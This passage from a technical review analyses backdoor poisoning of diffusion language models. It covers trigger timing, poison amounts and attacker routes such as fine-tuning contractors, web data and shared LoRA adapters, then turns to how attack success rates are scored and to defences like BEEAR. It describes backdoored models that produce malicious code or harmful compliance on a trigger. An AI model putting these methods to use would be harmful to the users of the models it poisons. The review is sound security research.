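Wang and colleagues' masking measurements, in which triggers acted mainly during the first few steps, also show that a trigger has much more influence than an ordinary word. They measured influence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the five most affected positions. In the three backdoored LLaDA models they followed through generation, the strongest ordinary word's influence never exceeded 1.2. The trigger's median influence before the first step was at least 3.4 for the hostile-tone backdoor and 4.6 for the malicious-code one.

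They also give a theoretical reason to expect an early effect. Let *P* be the distribution of complete responses *Y* when the trigger is present, and *Q* the distribution when it is masked. If $Z_t$ is a partly revealed response, the trigger's remaining influence is, on average,

$$\Delta_t = D(P_Y \,\|\, Q_Y) - D(P_{Z_t} \,\|\, Q_{Z_t})$$

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is the trigger's total effect on the response, and the second is the part already present in the revealed tokens. As more tokens appear, the second term can only grow or stay the same, so the remaining influence is greatest at the start and falls to zero at the end.

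The same reasoning applies when a model reveals its response from left to right, so an early effect is not unique to diffusion. But a diffusion model's first predictions cover every position, while an autoregressive model's first prediction covers only the next token. A trigger's effect on a line in the middle of a program can therefore show up immediately in a diffusion model. The defences by Wan and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both use these first predictions.

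However, the theorem covers the whole response, while the measurements are taken one position at a time. Wang and colleagues show how the two can differ. Suppose a model answers "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability when the trigger is present, and "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability when it is absent. In both cases, each position has an even chance of "yes" or "no", so the model's first predictions are identical. The trigger's effect appears only after the model has generated one of the words.

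The early effect seems hard to avoid for the malicious-code backdoor. When Wang and colleagues penalised differences in the first predictions during poisoning, the backdoor's success rate fell from 82 to 6 percent.

The brand-name backdoor behaves differently. In LLaDA, it succeeded on 96 percent of triggered prompts, but measuring how much individual words influenced the first predictions distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones no better than chance. A brand name can appear in many places in a recommendation, so the model may give it a small probability at many positions and settle on one later. Wang and colleagues did not track this backdoor through the later steps, so it is unknown when the trigger takes effect.

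## How many poisoned examples are needed, and who could supply them

The attacks on LLaDA-V and LaViDa poisoned a much larger share of the training data than most tests of ordinary poisoning on text models did. Wan and colleagues poisoned 20 percent of the training examples by default, whereas Cao and colleagues never poisoned more than 2.5 percent. The published figures don't fit the theory that ordinary poisoning works on any diffusion language model trained on enough poison, which would have explained the disagreement.

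### Comparing the amounts

How often a model trains on the attacker's text depends on both the poisoning rate and the length of training. The number of presentations, which counts each time a poisoned example comes up in training, measures this more directly than the poisoning rate. The refusal and insertion attacks on LLaDA-V had 4,000 presentations. The table lists the ordinary-poisoning experiments in order of presentations.

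| Experiment | Parts trained | Trigger | Target | Poisoning rate | Examples × epochs | Presentations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, LaViDa | Projector | Image patch | Dog becomes boat | 40% | 200 × 10 | 2,000 | 90.0% |
| Zhai and colleagues, LLaDA and Dream | LoRA matrices | Word | Four behaviours | 10% | 400 × 5 | 2,000 | 38.5–53.8% |
| Wan and colleagues, LLaDA-V | Projector | Image patch | Dog becomes boat | 20% | 100 × 40 | 4,000 | 94.5% |
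| Wan and colleagues, both models | Projector | Image patch | Refusal or tag | 20% | 200 × 20 | 4,000 | 92.5–98.5% |
| Cao and colleagues, from scratch | All | Word | Fixed text | 0.1% | Not reported | 19,200 | 0–9.4% |
| Cao and colleagues, partly fine-tuned | About 45% of weights | Word | Fixed text | 1% | Not reported | Up to 64,000 | 1.6–84.4% |
| Cao and colleagues, from scratch | All | Word | Fixed text | 0.5% | Not reported | 96,000 | 63.3–93.4% |
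| Cao and colleagues, from scratch | All | Word | Fixed text | 2.5% | Not reported | 480,000 | 85.9–98.4% |

The figures for the dog attacks assume that the 500 dog photos were the whole training set. The number of presentations for the small model is calculated from the number of updates, the 256 examples per update and the poisoning rate.

Success rates do not rise steadily with the number of presentations of poisoned examples. The small model learned almost nothing from 19,200 presentations, while LLaDA-V learned all three behaviours from 4,000. Success rates do not rise steadily with the poisoning rate either, since the attack succeeded more often on the small model with 0.5 percent poison than on LLaDA and Dream with 10 percent.

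In two experiments with different poisoning rates, each model trained on poisoned examples 2,000 times, but the attacks were not equally successful. LaViDa described dogs as boats for 90.0 percent of triggered images, although this was the hardest of the attacks on vision-language models. LLaDA and Dream showed the planted behaviours on only about half of triggered prompts.

Within a single study, using more poisoned examples usually made the attack more effective, as it did when Zhai and colleagues went from 40 to 800. But the other differences between the studies seem to matter more than the number of poisoned examples.

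The altered-masking attacks support this. With 0.1 percent of the data poisoned, ShadowMask and ordinary poisoning both showed the model poisoned examples 19,200 times, but ShadowMask was far more successful when the small model was trained from scratch. With 50 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, BadDLM made the base version of LLaDA respond in a Biblical style to 85.4 to 87.2 percent of triggered prompts. Using 200 poisoned examples raised this only to about 95 percent. So a masked diffusion model can learn a backdoor from a few dozen examples, at least when the attacker also controls the masking.

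### Other differences between the experiments

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, is an obvious possible explanation. The LLaDA-V attacks and the plain fine-tuning of LLaDA and Dream both used batches of 32 and ran for about 625 updates. But Wan and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0001 for refusals and insertions and 0.0002 for the dog attack, while Zhai and colleagues used 0.00001. The rates are not directly comparable, because one team trained a projector and the other trained LoRA matrices. Still, a tenfold difference could easily turn a reliable backdoor into a partial one, and testing this by rerunning the text baseline at a higher rate would take little compute.

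The learning rate is less likely to explain the failures on the small model, which trained for 75,000 updates at 0.00005. Input masking is a more likely cause, since it may have hidden the trigger in many of the passes that mattered most. The small model also had far fewer parameters, and its test required an exact match.

Repetition may also matter, because a few examples that the model trains on many times could work better or worse than many different examples that it trains on once. The two text collections allow a rough comparison. WikiText-103 has about 103 million words, enough for roughly 200,000 examples of the length Cao and colleagues used, so their training went through it about 95 times. The same amount of training covered OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens, only about once.

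If the team chose which examples to poison before training, a rate of 0.1 percent meant around 200 poisoned examples on WikiText-103, each repeated about 95 times, and around 19,000 on OpenWebText, each used about once. At that rate, ordinary poisoning failed on both datasets. At 0.5 percent, the sentence target worked better on OpenWebText and the command target worked better on WikiText-103, so neither repetition nor variety had a consistent advantage.

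### The finding that 250 documents can be enough

All these studies express the amount of poison as a percentage, but research on autoregressive models suggests that the absolute number of poisoned examples may matter more. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

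The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. A backdoored model should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

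The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

Further experiments tested whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the training data. The researchers continued training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, even when the poisoning rate varied from 0.1 to 5 percent. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo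 through OpenAI's public service.

Gibberish is an easy target, however, because the model doesn't have to produce any particular text. The test only checks that the output has become much less predictable. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the instruction and safety training that normally follows pretraining.

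The number of documents also understates the amount of poison. The autoregressive models' 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, most of them gibberish. The small diffusion model was trained on the eleven-word target sentence 19,200 times, which comes to about 211,000 words. The autoregressive models therefore trained on more of the attacker's text, despite having far fewer poisoned examples. This narrows the apparent gap between the two kinds of model, although learning random tokens is very different from learning a fixed sentence.

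Other work on autoregressive models suggests that larger models are easier to poison. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen 2.5 on between 3 and 50 poisoned examples and found that the 7-billion-parameter version needed fewer than the 1.5-billion one. It repeated the larger model's runs with up to 15 poisoned examples, but not those with 20 or more. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted fixed text during pretraining, and success rose with model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. If diffusion models behave the same way, ordinary poisoning may be easier on LLaDA than the experiments on a 139-million-parameter model suggest.

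### Whether the finding applies to diffusion models

No published study appears to have repeated the 250-document experiment on a diffusion language model. Existing attack papers varied the poisoning rate while keeping the total amount of training data fixed, so the number and percentage of poisoned examples always rose together and their effects can't be separated. A proper test would keep the same few hundred poisoned examples and add ten or a hundred times as much clean data. Fine-tuning LLaDA would be the way to do this with the least compute.

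It seems plausible that instruction fine-tuning requires a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, since masked diffusion gives the link between trigger and target the same average weight there as next-token training does. This number might be higher than for an autoregressive model, but there is no obvious reason for it to grow with the amount of clean data.

Pretraining is different because the masks can also hide the trigger. For a run of 400 random tokens, the passes that show the trigger and hide the whole target would provide only about 0.25% of the signal that next-token training does. In nearly all other passes, some of the gibberish is visible, so the model can predict more gibberish without using the trigger. A direct replication of the experiment on a diffusion model might therefore need far more than 250 documents. This problem should be much smaller for targets of a few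 tokens.

Souly and colleagues also found that attacks needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data for an attack to work. This doesn't reconcile the diffusion results either, because at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, about 17,000 of the small model's updates would have included at least one poisoned example, compared with about 625 for LLaDA-V.

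### Poisoning someone else's training data

An attacker who can only supply data has a much easier task if success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage. LLaDA-V's developers trained it on 10 million single-image examples in the main stage of visual instruction tuning. If the attack needs 20 percent of the data to be poisoned, the attacker would have to supply 2 million examples. If the 200 that worked in fine-tuning are enough, they would make up 0.002 percent of the data.

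On current evidence, ordinary poisoning of vision-language diffusion models is a realistic threat mainly to people who fine-tune on a small dataset from one outside source. An attacker who prepares all 1,000 examples can easily poison 200 of them. An attacker who uploads the data to a fine-tuning service normally affects only the model made for that account. Other people are at risk if they use that model, or if a customer uploads data that an attacker prepared. Souly and colleagues identify outside contractors who write fine-tuning data as a possible source of poisoned examples, though they note that the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of poisoning web data.

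A high poisoning rate also makes the attack easier to notice. If 20 percent of a dataset is poisoned, someone who reads 20 random examples has a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. At a rate of 0.1 percent, the chance is only 2 percent. An attacker who needs a high rate therefore depends on victims not inspecting their data.

Poisoning web-scale pretraining at these rates would be much harder. LLaDA was pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens, and 0.5 percent of that is 11.5 billion. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a typical pretraining collection. That falls between the 0.1 percent at which ordinary poisoning failed on the small diffusion model and the 0.5 percent at which it worked. But this is an upper estimate, and reaching it would require changing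 a large part of a closely watched website. If a few hundred or a few thousand documents were enough, the attacker would only need to publish them online and wait for a developer to collect them.

The attacker also needs the trigger to appear when people use the model. For an image backdoor, someone has to put the patch into pictures that the model will process, for instance by posting them on a website. If the trigger is a common word, ordinary users could activate the backdoor themselves. Wang and colleagues describe a poisoned coding model that may output a malicious command when the prompt contains "Please". However, a common trigger also makes the backdoor easier to discover by accident.

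### Releasing a poisoned model

An attacker who trains and releases the model faces almost none of these limits. Nobody else has to see the training data, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the poisoning rate low or make the examples look natural. The attacker also chooses the learning rate and the length of training, and can test the backdoor before release. If the backdoor works on only half of triggered prompts, the attacker can add more poisoned examples and retrain.

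The choice between ordinary poisoning and altered masking therefore matters less for this route than the attack papers suggest. Altered masking makes success more reliable for a given amount of poison, but this attacker can easily add more poison and release the best of several runs.

The harder part is persuading people to use the model. If the attacker succeeds, one poisoned release could affect many users, since people share and reuse open models. The attacker might not have to distribute a whole model. Zhai and colleagues trained their main backdoors with LoRA, which adds matrices to a model. People often share these matrices as a small separate file, called an adapter, for others to combine with a public model, and an attacker could share a poisoned adapter in the same way.

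### Which models are exposed

LLaDA and Dream are the two most widely used open-source diffusion language models, according to Zhai and colleagues (May 2026). LLaDA 2.0, from December 2025, extended open-weight diffusion models to 100 billion parameters. Open vision-language diffusion models include LLaDA-V, LaViDa and Dimple. Wang and colleagues write that people adapt open diffusion models with methods such as LoRA and that the version in use often comes from an untrusted third party, though they don't say how often.

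In 2025, Google DeepMind presented Gemini Diffusion and Inception Labs introduced Mercury, a chat model. Both companies offered their diffusion language models as hosted systems and did not publish the weights. Users can't download a poisoned copy by mistake, so the main risk to them comes from poisoned training data, the attack route with the weakest evidence for text models. The attack papers give no usage figures for any of these systems, so it is hard to judge how many people a successful attack could reach.

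Wan and colleagues, Zhai and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues describe attacks they ran in the laboratory and cite no case of anyone poisoning a diffusion language model outside one. But they were not looking for such cases, and a working backdoor would be hard to notice in normal use.

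## What attack success rates and clean scores measure

Every paper on backdoors in diffusion language models reports an attack success rate, but each team chose its own test inputs and its own rule for which responses count as successes.

| Study | Planted behaviour | What counts as a success | Tests per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, small model | Fixed text | The output starts with exactly the target tokens | 128 or more |
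| Zhai and colleagues | Brand name, malicious code | The expected text appears in the response | 500 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Harmful compliance | GPT-5 gives 4 or 5 on a five-point harm scale | 500 |
| Zhai and colleagues | Hostile tone | GPT-5 gives −2 or −3 on a scale from −3 to +3 | 500 |
| Wan and colleagues | Refusal, inserted tag, dog becomes boat | The response shows the behaviour, with no further rule stated | 200 |
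| Wang and colleagues | All of BadDLM's and ShadowMask's targets | Another language model finds the target's meaning, even in part | 100 |

The attack success rate depends on which scores count as a success. Zhai and colleagues use a harm scale with a cutoff of 4, which means that the response contains clearly prohibited content but does not directly answer the request. Only a 5 means full compliance. A response that goes along with the request without warnings but does not fully satisfy it gets a 3 and counts as a failure. The success rate would rise with a cutoff of 3 and fall with a cutoff of 5, but the paper doesn't report how the scores were distributed.

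Wan and colleagues give no rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. This matters little for the inserted tag, which a text search can find, but it matters more for the dog attack. If a model describes "a dog sitting in a boat", the attack succeeds if the test is whether "boat" appears, but fails if the test is whether the dog has disappeared.

### One answer, four verdicts

Suppose an attacker plants the sentence "Nike makes the best running shoes." Asked for advice with the trigger present, the model answers:

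> Many runners say that Nike makes the best shoes, but comfort matters more than the brand.

This answer fails the exact-match rule at the first word but passes a text search for "Nike". It would probably also pass the judge used by Wang and colleagues, because the judge's instructions accept a paraphrase or a recognisable part of the target. It might fail a judge with a cutoff. On the tone scale from −3 to +3, a +2 means "clearly favorable". This answer reports praise from other people and then plays it down, so it would probably fail if the attacker required at least +2.

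A model that always answered like this could therefore score 0 percent under two of the rules and 100 percent under the other two.

These differences don't explain why ordinary poisoning did worse on text models. Its lowest rate on LLaDA, 38.5 percent for the brand name, came under one of the most lenient rules. The exact-match rule is strict, but Cao and colleagues also applied it to ShadowMask, which often scored 100 percent. Comparisons between methods within one study are fairly safe because they share a scoring rule, but we can't learn much about which backdoor is stronger from similar rates in different studies.

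### What happens without the backdoor

Some target behaviours occur even without poisoning. Nike is a common answer to a question about shoes, and the unpoisoned LLaDA and Dream models named it in 2.7 percent and 5.8 percent of their responses to the test prompts, respectively. A success rate includes such responses even though the trigger did not cause them.

A simple correction removes them. If the model shows the behaviour on a share *s* of prompts with the trigger and a share *b* without it, then

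$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

estimates how often the trigger produces the behaviour where it would otherwise be absent. The formula assumes that the trigger never suppresses the behaviour. For the brand name after ordinary poisoning, using the unpoisoned model's rate as *b*, the correction only lowers LLaDA's 38.5 percent to 36.8.

The correction is larger for harmful compliance. Wang and colleagues found that the BadDLM backdoor in LLaDA produced compliance on 89 percent of prompts with the trigger and 18 percent without it, compared with 87 and 3 percent for Dream. Correcting for compliance without the trigger puts both backdoors at about 87 percent, which removes LLaDA's apparent lead.

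Comparing a backdoored model's outputs with and without the trigger isolates the trigger's effect. Comparing its false activation rate with an unpoisoned model's rate on prompts without the trigger shows whether the attack changed the model's behaviour in general. For example, Dream with a brand-name backdoor named the brand on 4 percent of prompts without the trigger. The unpoisoned Dream did so slightly more often, though on a larger set of prompts, so the 4 percent rate doesn't suggest that the backdoor activates without its trigger.

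A third control is to show the trigger to an unpoisoned model. "Sudo" is a real command that runs other commands with administrator rights, so it might push even a clean model towards system commands. Wan and colleagues ran this control for the black square and found no effect. Zhai and colleagues report a malicious-code rate of zero for the unpoisoned models, but they don't say whether those prompts contained "sudo".

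### How precise the rates are

A success rate from a limited number of tests is an estimate. For the inserted tag, LLaDA-V showed the behaviour on 185 of 200 images, or 92.5 percent. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tests, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With 185 successes in 200 tests, the interval runs from about 88 to 95 percent.

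Wan and colleagues tested several triggers on LLaDA-V, using 200 images. The results don't show that the blended picture (93.0 percent) or the four corner patches (95.0 percent) worked better than the single black square. The noise patch reached 98.5 percent, with an interval from about 96 to 99 percent, and its lead over the black square is too large to be explained by the choice of test images.

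A measured rate of zero is also uncertain, because no false activations in 200 tests is compatible with a true rate of just under 2 percent. At that rate, a service handling 10,000 ordinary pictures a day would produce almost 200 unexplained refusals, and someone would notice. Testing whether a backdoor is well hidden therefore requires far more clean inputs than testing whether it works.

Some published figures don't match the stated number of tests. Cao and colleagues say they used 128 outputs for their headline rates, but one of those rates, 98.83 percent, isn't possible with 128 outputs. It fits 253 out of 256. Zhai and colleagues report rates of 2.7 and 94.5 percent on 500 prompts, which would be 13.5 and 472.5 responses. Averaging two runs could produce these half counts, though the paper doesn't mention doing so. These mismatches hardly change the rates, but they make it harder to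 calculate the right confidence interval.

The interval also covers only the choice of test inputs, not the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues trained two malicious-code backdoors with the same trigger. The retrained one succeeded 82 percent of the time and the other at least 93 percent, though their settings may have differed.

### The same backdoors under a second judge

Wang and colleagues retested the released BadDLM backdoors with a different judge. Their results may be a second measurement of the same models, but neither paper says whether the released adapters are the ones that produced the original figures.

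| Model | Planted behaviour | Original rate | Rate in the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Brand name | 91.2% | 96% |
| LLaDA | Hostile tone | 94.5% | 88% |
| LLaDA | Harmful compliance | 91.8% | 89% |
| LLaDA | Malicious code | 94.8% | 100% |
| Dream | Brand name | 94.1% | 92% |
| Dream | Hostile tone | 93.2% | 99% |
| Dream | Harmful compliance | 91.3% | 87% |
| Dream | Malicious code | 90.5% | 97% |

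The largest drop is for LLaDA's hostile tone, from 94.5 to 88 percent. With 100 prompts, the confidence interval around 88 percent runs from about 80 to 93 percent, so the original figure lies just outside it. But one gap of this size could easily arise by chance among eight comparisons.

The attack success rate for malicious code rose on both models, probably partly because the judge changed. The original test searched for the expected text, while the second used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which could also accept an incomplete or differently worded command. For the hostile tone, the rate fell on LLaDA and rose on Dream, so the second judge wasn't consistently stricter or more lenient.

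Running both judges on the same saved responses would separate the judge's effect from the other differences. Having people rate a sample of the responses would also help. Neither paper reports checking its judge against human ratings, so it isn't known which set of figures is more accurate.

### "No drop detected" and "no harm"

Attack papers often say that a backdoor preserves clean performance. The evidence is usually a benchmark score that barely changed, and how well this supports the claim depends on the size of the benchmark.

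The MMMU scores for LLaDA-V and LaViDa fit a set of 900 questions. The clean LLaDA-V answered 442 correctly, or 49.1 percent. One standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.491\times 0.509}{900}}\approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 percentage points. For the difference between two such scores it is about 2.4 points if the errors are independent. The refusal backdoor cost LLaDA-V 0.7 points and the dog backdoor 1.9, so neither loss stands out from noise by this standard.

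Both models answered the same questions, so their errors are not really independent. If *m* answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the standard error of the net change is roughly $\sqrt{m}$ questions. With the dog backdoor, LLaDA-V answered 17 fewer questions correctly. That loss is probably real if 60 answers changed, which gives a standard error of about 8 questions, but chance could explain it if 150 changed, which gives about 12. Wan and colleagues report only the totals, not how many answers changed, so both remain possible.

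The three backdoored LaViDa models answered 18, 15 and 20 fewer questions correctly than the clean model. All three comparisons use the same clean model, so they are not independent. If that model happened to do unusually well, every backdoored model would seem damaged.

Zhai and colleagues used MMLU, a much larger benchmark with about 14,000 questions and a standard error of about 0.4 points. BadDLM's losses of at most 0.2 points are within that range, while the losses of 0.9 to 1.4 points from preference training are harder to attribute to sampling error. Their programming benchmark, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so each one is worth 0.6 points. LLaDA's reported score on it fell from 50.4 to between 50.2 and 50.3. That drop is less than half a problem, so the scores are presumably averages over several attempts. With so few problems, they can't rule out a loss of several points.

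An evaluation can fail to detect a drop in clean score even when there is one. To show that a backdoor lowers the score by less than two points, a team would need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude a larger drop. If the two models are equally good, score near 50 percent and make independent errors, that takes about 4,800 questions for each model. Comparing their answers question by question would take fewer.

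The measured change in clean score also depends on the comparison model. Wan and colleagues compared each backdoored model with one fine-tuned on clean data, so any difference comes from the poison or from chance. Zhai and colleagues list the same clean score for all four behaviours, which suggests that they used the original model without further training. If so, their differences would combine the effects of the poison and of fine-tuning in general.

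Even a precise benchmark can't detect changes in behavior it doesn't test. A multiple-choice exam, for example, can't show that a model's longer answers have become worse. LLaDA with the harmful-compliance backdoor sometimes complied with harmful prompts even without the trigger, and MMLU would not have detected this.

Cao and colleagues also graded LLaDA's written answers, which is closer to what users care about. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average grade for correctness, relevance, coherence and helpfulness was 4.43 after clean fine-tuning and 4.36 with the backdoor. But the 256 test prompts came from the same collection as the training data.

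### Refusals from a model that cannot see

A change that damages a model can also raise its attack success rate. Wan and colleagues found that masking visual tokens suppressed all three planted behaviours in LLaDA-V, but refusals became slightly more common again at very high masking rates, such as 75 percent.

They suggest the backdoor did not cause this rise. A model that receives only a quarter of a picture may decline to describe it because it cannot see enough. The test checks only whether the model refused, so it counts this as a successful attack, as it would a refusal planted by the backdoor.

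Masking the same share of tokens in a clean model would show how many refusals come from missing information. This check is also useful for targets other than refusal. Pruning LaViDa's weights, for instance, raised the share of ordinary dog photos that it described as boats from 2 to 12 percent, because a damaged model makes more mistakes and some of them happen to match the target.

### Which half of a joint trigger does the work

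An attacker can combine two triggers, such as a patch in the picture and a word in the prompt. The backdoor may depend on only one of them, even if the success rate is high when both are present.

In *When One Modality Rules Them All*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found this in InstructPix2Pix, which is not a language model but a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions. They paired a visual trigger with a text trigger and poisoned 1, 5 or 10 percent of the training data. In some runs each poisoned example contained both triggers, and in others it contained only one of them.

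For each output, they measured how much closer it was to the attacker's target image than to the normal result. Call this score *v*. They then split the total effect between the two triggers with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds. For the text trigger *T* and the image trigger *I*, it is

$$\phi_T=\tfrac12\left[v(T)-v(\varnothing)\right]+\tfrac12\left[v(I,T)-v(I)\right]$$

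The first bracket is the effect of adding the text trigger to a clean input, and the second is the effect of adding it when the image trigger is already there. They also calculated an interaction, which is positive if the two triggers together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

In all 18 settings, the text trigger accounted for most of the effect, with values from 0.74 to 1.00, compared with 0.004 to 0.14 for the image trigger, and the interaction was negative. The table shows the effect of each trigger on its own, calculated from these published values, for two pairs at 5 percent poison with both triggers in every poisoned example.

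| Trigger pair | Image trigger alone | Text trigger alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| White box and "mignneko" | 0.009 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Eyeglasses and "anonymous" | 0.216 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

The white box had almost no effect as a visual trigger. The eyeglasses had some effect alone but added nothing when the trigger word was present. Testing only the word and visual trigger together would have shown a strong joint backdoor in both cases. But an attacker could leave the image unchanged and use only the word, so removing the visual trigger would give no protection.

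In *BackdoorVLM*, VL-Trojan's two-part trigger worked only through its text half, which shows that one part of a joint trigger can account for all of its success in language models too. This problem doesn't arise for the black square that Wan and colleagues used in LLaDA-V, because they used no text trigger. Anyone who tries a joint trigger on a vision-language diffusion model should report the attack success rate with neither part, each part alone, and both together.

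### What the rate leaves out

An attack success rate measures whether the target appeared and usually leaves out the rest of the response. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this for image-generating diffusion models with *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences. They grouped its measures into *specificity* (what happens with the trigger), *utility* (performance on clean inputs) and *efficiency* (running time and the amount of poisoned data).

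Their main addition is the preservation success rate, which measures how much of the user's request survives when the trigger is present. Suppose a user asks for a furry cat in a suitcase and the backdoor turns pictures black and white. GPT-4o answers a question about the target, such as whether the picture is black and white, and questions about the request, such as whether there is a cat and whether it is in the suitcase. An attack that produces a grey blur would succeed on the first question and fail on the others.

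Lin and colleagues argue that earlier evaluation methods were hard to reuse. One team had trained a separate classifier for each of its three targets, and another relied on an image classifier whose categories often didn't match the target. A single judge model that answers questions in words can handle most targets, though it can make mistakes. Researchers who share a set of measures must still decide how many tests to run.

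The preservation rate would also work well for text. For the malicious-code backdoor, it could be the share of triggered programs that still do what the user asked. Programmers are more likely to run a program that works, so a higher rate would make the backdoor more dangerous. None of the attack papers on diffusion language models reports such a figure. Zhai and colleagues give an example in which the function still works, but a text search for the command would also count programs that don't run or that contain the command only in a comment.

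The attack success rate also does not measure severity. A refusal to describe a photo and a command that deletes files each count as one success. Wang and colleagues' judge recorded whether the target appeared fully or only partly, but the published rates combine the two.

Tests without the trigger are weak evidence of how a model responds to inputs that merely resemble it. Wan and colleagues measured false activations on photos without the square, but not on photos with a dark object in the same corner. Zhai and colleagues, whose trigger consists of several separate words, report the success rate when all the words are present but not when only some are. A backdoor that also responds to inputs resembling its trigger would be easier to discover by accident, and would activate falsely more often in ordinary use than the reported rate.

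Finally, the test conditions may differ from real use. In the small-model tests by Cao and colleagues, the model generated all the text around the trigger, with no user prompt to respond to. The BadDLM tests used the kinds of request that the attacker had planned for. According to Zhai and colleagues, the brand-name backdoor makes the model mention Nike when someone asks about shoes but not when someone asks for dinner ideas, even with the trigger in the prompt. The success rate across everything people ask a chatbot could therefore be much lower than the 91.2 percent measured on shopping requests.

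## Whether the backdoor can be detected and removed

Zhai et al. and Cao et al. report that the defences they tried did not remove their backdoors without also damaging the model. But in November 2026, Wang et al. used a short round of retraining to cut the average success rate of the released BadDLM backdoors and a new set of ShadowMask backdoors from 95 to 1 percent. Both results can be right because most of the defences in the attack papers did not include a search for the trigger, and training on text without the trigger does little to change how a model responds to it.

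### What BadDLM survived

Clean fine-tuning is the easiest defence to try, and people who download a model often do it anyway to adapt it to their own task. Zhai and colleagues continued training their backdoored models on Dolly-15k, a general instruction dataset, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. After 15 epochs, three times as many as they used to plant the backdoors, the attack success rate had fallen only slightly and was still well above the 64 to 76 percent that preference training had reached without any clean fine-tuning afterwards.

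The training loss may explain this. The backdoored model already answers prompts without "sudo" normally, so clean examples cause only small updates, and no clean example penalises the attacker's response to "sudo". The backdoor can weaken only as a side effect of these updates. A higher learning rate might cause more of these side effects, but Zhai and colleagues don't give the rate they used for this test.

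Zhai and colleagues also tried BEEAR, a 2024 defence for autoregressive models. It searches for a change to the model's internal representations that brings out the unwanted behaviour, then trains the model to behave normally despite that change. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but Zhai and colleagues assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor does, an advantage that defenders would rarely have in practice. The table shows the success rate on LLaDA, with the MMLU score in brackets.

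| Planted behaviour | No BEEAR | 3 epochs | 9 epochs | 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name | 91.2% (65.4) | 86.1% (65.3) | 84.3% (65.0) | 66.9% (57.8) |
| Hostile tone | 94.5% (65.3) | 90.9% (65.2) | 85.2% (64.8) | 61.4% (56.5) |
| Harmful compliance | 91.8% (65.3) | 86.2% (65.1) | 83.8% (64.6) | 69.6% (56.1) |
| Malicious code | 94.8% (65.3) | 84.5% (65.1) | 80.6% (64.8) | 57.6% (54.9) |

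Nine epochs of BEEAR lowered the backdoor's success rate by 7 to 14 points and lowered the MMLU score by less than one point. Fifteen epochs brought the success rate down to between 57.6 and 69.6 percent, which is still dangerous, and lowered the MMLU score by 8 to 10 points. Guessing scores about 25 on MMLU, so the model lost around a fifth to a quarter of its lead over guessing.

The sudden drop in MMLU after the ninth epoch suggests that training went too far or became unstable. Zhai and colleagues do not describe how they adapted BEEAR to masked diffusion or whether they tuned its settings, so a better-adapted version might do less damage.

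### Changing the prompt

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and tries to destroy the trigger before the model processes the prompt. Cao and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on a LLaDA-8B-Instruct model with a ShadowMask backdoor.

The first defence was to delete 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent of the prompt's tokens at random. With less than 10 percent deleted, the attack success rate mostly stayed above 90 percent. Deleting more tokens lowered it further but made the answers much worse. Without deletion, about 85 percent of the clean model's answers and about 82 percent of the backdoored model's passed the quality test. With 10 percent or more of the tokens deleted, those shares fell below 70 and 60 percent.

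Deleting 5 percent of the prompt at random was very unlikely to work as a defence if the trigger is a single token, because it removes the trigger only 5 percent of the time. A defender would have to delete half of every prompt to halve the attack's success rate. The result is therefore weak evidence of how firmly the model had learned the backdoor.

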